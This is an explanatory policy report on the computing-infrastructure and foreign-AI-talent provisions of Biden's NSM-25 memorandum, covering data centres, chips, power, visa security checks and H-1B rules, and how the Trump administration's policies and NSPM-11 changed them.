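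**Public investment.** Biden directed five agencies or groups of agencies to use their existing powers to invest in "strategic domestic and foreign AI technologies and adjacent fields", and to assess whether they needed new ones. He named no sum or company. In August 2025, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that it had promised but not yet paid. No public evidence connects that deal to NSM-25.

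The research resource and the push for permits clearly continued, and the government built and invested on a larger scale than Biden had required. But these policies had other legal bases and Trump strongly supported them, so they would probably have gone ahead without the memorandum.

### Goals without factories or targets

In NSM-25, Biden did not order any chip factories to be built or say how many chips the country should make. Nvidia could meet even the goal of "developing" the best chips by designing them in California and having TSMC make them in Taiwan. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard*, likewise listed chip design and abundant computing power among American strengths without mentioning manufacturing.

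The money for factories came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided a tax credit and $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies. A White House fact sheet said NSM-25 would improve the "security and diversity of chip supply chains". The tasking on critical nodes dealt with security, but no order in subsections 3.1 or 3.2 specifically required agencies to find more suppliers.

Shaw noted in January 2025 that Trump had called the CHIPS Act less efficient than tariffs, but expected him to pursue many of its goals, which Trump did, partly by different means. Besides the Intel deal, he signed a law in July 2025 that raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%.

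NSM-25's public text also contained no order to impose or tighten export controls. The Department of Commerce had restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, under a separate law. Asked about these controls on the White House press call, an official said that NSM-25 emphasized "the importance of maintaining those policies" and of adapting to attempts to get around them.

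Trump could therefore change the controls while NSM-25 was still in force. In May 2025 his administration dropped a rule the Biden administration had issued that January, which would have limited chip exports to most countries. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China.

The best-known figure connected with NSM-25 comes from Sullivan's speech launching the memorandum, not from its text. He said the country risked falling behind without "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power". One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Sullivan gave no exact amount and set no deadline beyond "the next few years", and Biden gave no agency a target for new power.

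### From Biden's building order to Trump's roadmap

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, which was much more concrete than NSM-25. The Departments of Defense and Energy each had to find at least three federal sites where companies could lease land for large AI data centres, which were meant to be fully operating by the end of 2027. Developers had to pay their own costs and supply enough clean power to match their needs. The White House also promised low electricity prices for consumers and a market in which small companies could compete with large ones.

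Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025, the day he released his AI Action Plan. The White House describes building AI infrastructure as one of the plan's three pillars. In an order he signed that day, Trump told agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for the equipment that supports them. He also told them to exempt more projects from full environmental review and to open federal land to developers. As Shaw had predicted six months earlier, Trump kept Biden's idea of using federal sites but dropped the requirement for clean power. The order favoured gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants.

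Faster federal permits remove only some of the delays. State and local authorities decide most questions of land use, and a finished data centre is useless until a utility connects it. Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the American lead in computing "fragile" because grid limits, permitting rules and political opposition are all becoming tighter constraints.

The Action Plan also called for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Trump adopted the idea in NSPM-11. Section 4(b) gave his science adviser and budget director until 3 September 2026 to write a roadmap for giving every national security agency adequate access to advanced computing. According to the White House text, the roadmap should include new high-security AI facilities and a "test range" for trying out AI for national security uses. Biden had told each agency to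 consider AI in its own building plans, whereas Trump wanted one plan for all of them. Putting the budget director partly in charge should make funding easier to arrange, although Congress still has to approve the money. The government has not announced that the roadmap is finished.

### How much computing power is in the United States?

In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the worldwide total had reached the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by May 2026. If the American share had stayed the same, the United States would have had roughly 15 million of those.

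That figure is rough because it combines a share and a total from different years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also explains that an "H100-equivalent" compares chips by their speed on paper, which can differ from their speed in use. But the lead is large enough that even a considerable error would not erase it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) identifies SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre and puts a major Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of its capacity. Investment in American computing infrastructure doubled to 1.4% of GDP by the first quarter of 2026.

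The United States is much weaker at making the chips. TSMC has produced advanced processors in Arizona since late 2024, and it has announced more plants since saying in 2022 that its first two there would eventually make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. By comparison, Zeng puts TSMC's worldwide target for its 3-nanometre process alone at 165,000 wafers a month. Neither TSMC nor Intel regularly publishes the output of its American plants.

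Intel offers TSMC some competition in the newest technology. It brought a 2-nanometre-class chip to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Intel makes that chip in Arizona, but it is a laptop processor and cannot replace Nvidia's accelerators.

### The argument over building at home

The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues for building the next generation of AI data centres securely in the United States. American agencies can protect a site more easily at home, and no foreign government can seize it or cut off its power. The realistic alternative is often a data centre abroad, and Phillips-Robins notes that Gulf states are offering developers energy and capital.

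The first objection is the amount of electricity needed. American data centres of all kinds used nearly 313 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 36 gigawatts, according to Canary Media. That is more than the United Kingdom generated. Canary Media cites an S&P Global forecast that demand could nearly triple by 2030, an increase of as much as 70 gigawatts. Other analysts expect many planned projects to be late or never built. Sullivan's "tens" of gigawatts looks reasonable on these numbers. Even "hundreds" is possible if much of the power comes from wind and solar, because those plants produce well below their full capacity on average. If supply doesn't keep up, households could face higher bills to support an industry that few of them chose to host.

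The data centres' effect on the climate depends on which power plants supply them. Biden required faster permitting to be consistent with the country's climate goals, but Trump dropped that condition. Trump favours gas plants, which can run when the wind drops, but a gas plant built for AI may emit carbon dioxide for decades. That is a strong objection to how he wants to power the data centres. It is a weaker objection to building them in the United States, because moving a data centre abroad would not help the climate if the foreign grid were dirtier.

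Concentrating computers in one country also makes its power grid a more valuable target. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, Feith says American counterintelligence should cover the grid and data-centre hardware, among other areas.

Building data centres in the United States increases dependence on Taiwan for now, because developers fill them with chips that TSMC makes. Factories in Arizona reduce this dependence only if the other production steps move too. TSMC made its first Blackwell wafer there in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korean companies. A blockade of Taiwan would stop most new accelerators from reaching American data centres. Chips already installed would keep working, which is an advantage of having them in the country, but their owners could not easily replace them as they failed or fell behind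 newer designs.

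## How was NSM-25 to bring in foreign AI experts, and what happened?

American AI companies depend on foreign-born scientists as well as foreign-made chips. Biden declared in paragraph 3.1(b) of NSM-25 that making it easier for noncitizens "highly skilled in AI and related fields" to enter and work in the country lawfully "constitutes a national security priority". In *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Constanza Vidal Bustamante called this "a bold statement" for an election season.

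The declaration gave no foreign researcher a right to a visa. It mainly helped officials inside the government, who could now cite national security when asking for more visa staff.

### Existing powers only

The broadest of the four instructions in paragraph 3.1(c) directed the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use "all available legal authorities" to help quickly bring in experts in AI and related fields such as chip design and production, subject to "appropriate vetting". This added to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had already directed the State Department to speed up visa appointments for people coming to work on, study or research AI, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. Of the other three instructions, two called for economic studies and one for a meeting about security checks on visa applicants.

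The agencies could use only the powers they already had. Congress limits the number of visas and green cards (permanent residence permits), and Biden could not raise those limits through a memorandum. The H-1B is the main work visa for graduates, and most private employers compete for 85,000 new ones a year. Congress also allows roughly 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, counting family members, and limits each country's share, so Indian applicants can wait decades.

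Shaw listed routes that agencies could still improve, including the O-1A visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual cap, and Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work after they graduate. He also listed Schedule A, a set of occupations for which the Department of Labor has already decided there are too few American workers. Employers filling those jobs can sponsor a green card without the usual test of the local labour market. But Biden did not assign the Department of Labor to this work, so the three agencies he named could not have changed the list themselves.

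### One researcher's visa application

When an American company wants to hire an AI researcher who lives in Beijing, the researcher must apply at a consulate even after immigration officials approve the company's request for a work visa. A security check may follow. The fullest public account of that check is *Border Security* (2005), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, though some details have probably changed since.

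1. **Interview.** A consular officer checks the researcher's name against a government database, takes fingerprints and a photograph, and asks about the job. If nothing worries the officer, the visa usually follows within a day.
2. **Technology concern.** The officer compares the researcher's background and planned work with the Technology Alert List, which covers fields where knowledge could harm the United States if someone used it against the country. JD Supra's *Navigating Administrative Processing and Heightened Visa Vetting Procedures* gives AI as an example. If the work matches, the officer asks Washington for what NSM-25 called a "secure advisory opinion". The State Department's own term is "security advisory opinion", and it calls the technology version Visas Mantis.
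3. **Temporary refusal.** The officer refuses the visa for the time being. The online tracker then reads "Refused", and the State Department tells its posts not to reveal that they have requested an opinion, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating Visa Administrative Processing*, a law firm's guide.
4. **Checks in Washington.** State Department specialists and other agencies look for signs that the researcher might pass technology abroad illegally. The department's consular bureau combines their answers into one opinion, which may raise an objection, raise none or ask for more information.
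5. **Decision.** The officer in Beijing reads the opinion and grants or denies the visa.

The delay comes mostly at the fourth step. The State Department claims to clear 80% of these opinions within two weeks, according to the Mondaq copy of the law firm's guide, but the guide gives a range of two weeks to six months for people working with sensitive technology. A researcher facing a six-month wait without explanation may take a job in another country.

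Biden told his national security adviser to convene agencies to explore two remedies. The first was to narrow the criteria that trigger a request, which would help at step two. If officers treat all AI as sensitive, for instance, a specialist in medical scans may face the same check as a specialist in missile guidance. Criteria based on how the AI is used would send only the missile specialist's case to Washington. The second was "adequate resourcing", which would shorten the queue at step four.

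Some evidence suggests that the second remedy works. GAO found that the average technology check fell from 67 days in spring 2003 to about 15 days in November 2004, after the State Department created a dedicated team. The added staff were part of the reason, but agencies had also agreed to answer within ten working days and the FBI had stopped routinely clearing each case.

The case for narrower triggers is less certain. Consular officers sent roughly 20,000 of these requests a year at the time, and fewer than 2% ended in a refusal. But officers may not have been able to tell in advance which cases were harmless, and agencies also used the information on people they let in to guard against illegal technology transfers.

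No public record shows that the meeting, due by 22 January 2025, took place. BAL, an immigration law firm, had expected no immediate change in visa processing (*Biden Issues AI Memorandum One Year After AI Executive Order*, 2024). If the officials did meet, they announced no reform of the checks.

### What the economists found

There is more evidence of the two studies. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) came out on 14 January 2025, more than three months before the deadline. Its main text doesn't mention NSM-25, but the report links to a statement about the memorandum by Biden's economic adviser, Lael Brainard. It covers AI talent at home and abroad, as Biden had requested, so it is probably the analysis he ordered.

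The Council's economists classified 154 of the 2,320 degree fields in federal data for 2022 as relevant to AI. They counted degrees instead of jobs because a graduate with the right training may work in finance but could switch to AI. Counting only degrees in "artificial intelligence" would also have missed most of the potential workforce, since American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in that field that year, compared with 1,484 in computer science.

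Their wide definition covers 154 fields, including audio engineering technology and occupational safety technology, so many "AI-relevant" graduates are not AI experts.

| AI-relevant degree | Growth in number, 2010–2022 | Share earned by noncitizens | Yearly growth in software-related degrees, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | More than doubled | 11% (2022) | 8.2% |
| Master's | 71% | 40–60% (latest five years) | 8.5% |
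| Doctorate | 48% | 59% (2022) | 2.9% |

The report's summary gives the noncitizen share of doctorates as "nearly half", but its main text gives 59%. The economists may have confused this share with the one for science and engineering as a whole, which they put at around half.

They also found that China awarded 99% more science and engineering doctorates than the United States in 2022, up from 65% more in 2018. The United States still led by their measure of quality, producing 90% more of the top AI researchers with doctorates than China did. But its share of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at a leading conference, fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's rose from 11% to 28%.

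China's gain probably owes more to people who trained or stayed in China than to researchers leaving American laboratories. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Immigration rules were still a common complaint. The Council of Economic Advisers reported that 60% of noncitizens with AI doctorates in the United States had immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of those in other countries. More than half of the noncitizens with AI doctorates who had left the United States said immigration problems had played some part. The Council also estimated that almost exactly as many AI researchers leave the country after their doctorates as arrive. If so, keeping even a modest share of those who leave would produce a net gain.

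The National Economic Council published its study at the same time. The talent report cites this study, the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), subtitled *Power and Permitting*, as "NEC (2025)". Unlike the talent report, it states that NSM-25 required it. Biden had suggested five areas for it to cover, including chips, capital and skilled workers.

The published document deals mainly with electricity and permits and has nothing on foreign talent. It forecasts that data centres will use about 7–12% of American electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023, and recommends reusing the grid connections of closed coal plants. The subtitle suggests that officials may have planned companion volumes on the other areas, but none appears to have come out.

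### The argument over openness

Paul Scharre, another contributor to the CNAS commentary, called the ability to attract the world's talent an "asymmetric advantage" over China, and described American barriers to skilled immigration as the country's biggest self-inflicted setback in the AI competition. The talent report's numbers support his case. China has more than four times as many people as the United States and trains far more scientists, so the United States is unlikely to catch up through its own graduates alone. But it can recruit from the whole world, including China.

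Vidal Bustamante accepted that foreign experts could help sooner than newly trained Americans, but thought Biden had neglected domestic workers. Biden mentioned developing talent at home in only one sentence, in paragraph 3.1(b), and none of the four taskings was specifically about training Americans. The tension between recruiting foreigners and employing Americans was sharpest in chipmaking, because Biden had also promoted the CHIPS Act as a source of good American jobs. Vidal Bustamante asked whether the government would reserve chip jobs that need no advanced degree for American workers, and expected opposition from both parties.

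Some of that opposition came within a week, in an article for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration. *President Biden Directs Agencies to Fast Track Immigrant Visas* (Jacobs, 2024) argued that employers facing a real shortage would raise wages, yet wages in most science and engineering occupations had fallen between 2017 and 2022, and had barely grown in technology jobs. Many Americans with the relevant degrees also worked in other fields. Jacobs feared that officials would use the memorandum to exempt employers from the labour-market test for green cards.

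Jacobs misread the visa tasking as an order about green cards. Biden had written "all visa applicants", and security checks also affect students and temporary workers. The point about wages is stronger, but it concerns a much larger group than AI researchers. The Council of Economic Advisers cited a survey in which AI professionals' salaries rose by 10–13% between 2021 and 2022, and found that advertisements for AI software jobs grew by almost 32% a year from 2015 to 2022. Neither set of figures is conclusive, since job advertisements are not the same as hires. Together they make a good case for admitting specialists, but a weaker one for relaxing the rules across all of science and engineering.

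Biden wanted to admit more foreign researchers, but his warnings about insiders and research partnerships implied that a few might be spies. He left "appropriate vetting" undefined. Vidal Bustamante asked whether officials would judge people by their ties to particular countries or institutions, and whether the same rules would apply to companies and universities. An agency afraid of being blamed for admitting a spy could have checked everyone, which would have defeated the purpose of the faster visas.

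The case for strict checks predates NSM-25. In 2019, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), State Department official Christopher Ford argued for closer scrutiny of Chinese students and researchers to find the occasional "bad apples" acquiring technology for China's military. Insider thefts at American companies show that the danger is real. But visa checks happen before people arrive, so they cannot detect someone whom a foreign service recruits years later. A researcher who is refused a visa may also use their skills at a Chinese laboratory instead. Checks aimed at particular military links are therefore easier to justify than suspicion of a whole nationality.

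### Visa policy under Trump

Trump sent mixed signals about skilled immigration before taking office. Shaw quoted Trump's remark that "we need smart people coming into our country", but noted that Trump had given senior posts to Stephen Miller and Tom Homan, who had backed cuts to H-1B visas in his first term. By the time he rescinded NSM-25, Trump had used existing powers to make most skilled immigration harder, which shows the weakness of relying on those powers to make it easier.

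On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation that made employers pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker coming from abroad. Officials later exempted people already in the country who were changing their status, such as foreign students finishing a degree. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld the fee, and the US Chamber of Commerce appealed. The proclamation initially ran to 21 September 2026 and could be extended. A leading laboratory that pays researchers millions of dollars could afford the fee far more easily than a university or a start-up.

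The Department of Homeland Security also changed how it chooses among H-1B applicants when there are too many. Under a rule that took effect on 27 February 2026, applicants with jobs in the highest of four wage bands get four entries in the lottery, while those in the lowest band get one. The rule should help well-paid AI researchers. It may hurt young companies that offer a modest salary and a large equity stake, because the bands are based on wages.

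Delays at consulates grew as well. In December 2025 the State Department announced wider vetting of H-1B applicants, then abruptly suspended that month's interviews. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) reported that consulates moved some appointments to as late as April 2027. Faster security checks in Washington do little to help applicants who cannot get an interview.

Other restrictions depended on nationality. MIT's *USCIS Places Hold on Processing Benefit Applications* told students and staff from 39 countries to expect delays to work permits, H-1B and O-1 petitions and green cards. In January 2026 the State Department paused immigrant visas for people from 75 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations*. China and India, the largest foreign sources of AI talent, were on neither list, but Iran was on both. In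 May 2026 immigration officials also said in a memorandum that letting someone get a green card without leaving the country was an extraordinary favour.

**Chinese students.** A proclamation that Trump signed in May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian research serves the armed forces. Biden kept it in force, though he called for more foreign AI experts. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. But in August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled.

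Caixin Global's *Tighter Visa Scrutiny Drives Chinese STEM Students to Give Up* (2025) describes applicants such as Li Hua, who had a solid academic record but was refused a visa on national security grounds after administrative processing. An education consultant told Caixin that many genuine students would stop applying or choose other countries.

No published figures isolate the effect of these policies on AI researchers. The nearest evidence is a broader survey by the Institute of International Education, which found that new foreign enrolments at American universities fell by 17% in autumn 2025. Some of the students who did not enrol would have studied AI, but the survey does not show how many. The effect on laboratories would also take time to appear, because a student who began a doctorate in 2025 would typically finish around 2030.

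### Recruiting for the government instead

Section 5 of NSPM-11 covers the government's own need for skilled people and contains no order to attract foreign experts. It tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical staff faster. The government's personnel office had until 3 October 2026 to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts who could help with national security problems when needed. Intelligence and defence officials had the same deadline to develop and start an AI training course for national security staff.

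In other parts of NSM-25, Biden had also ordered agencies to recruit and train AI staff, so this half of his talent policy survived in a new form, as Shaw had expected. Section 5 does not explicitly exclude foreigners from the reserve, but in practice most could not do its classified work because security clearances normally require American citizenship. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs much of the immigration system, has a role in setting up the reserve but no instruction to help anyone immigrate.
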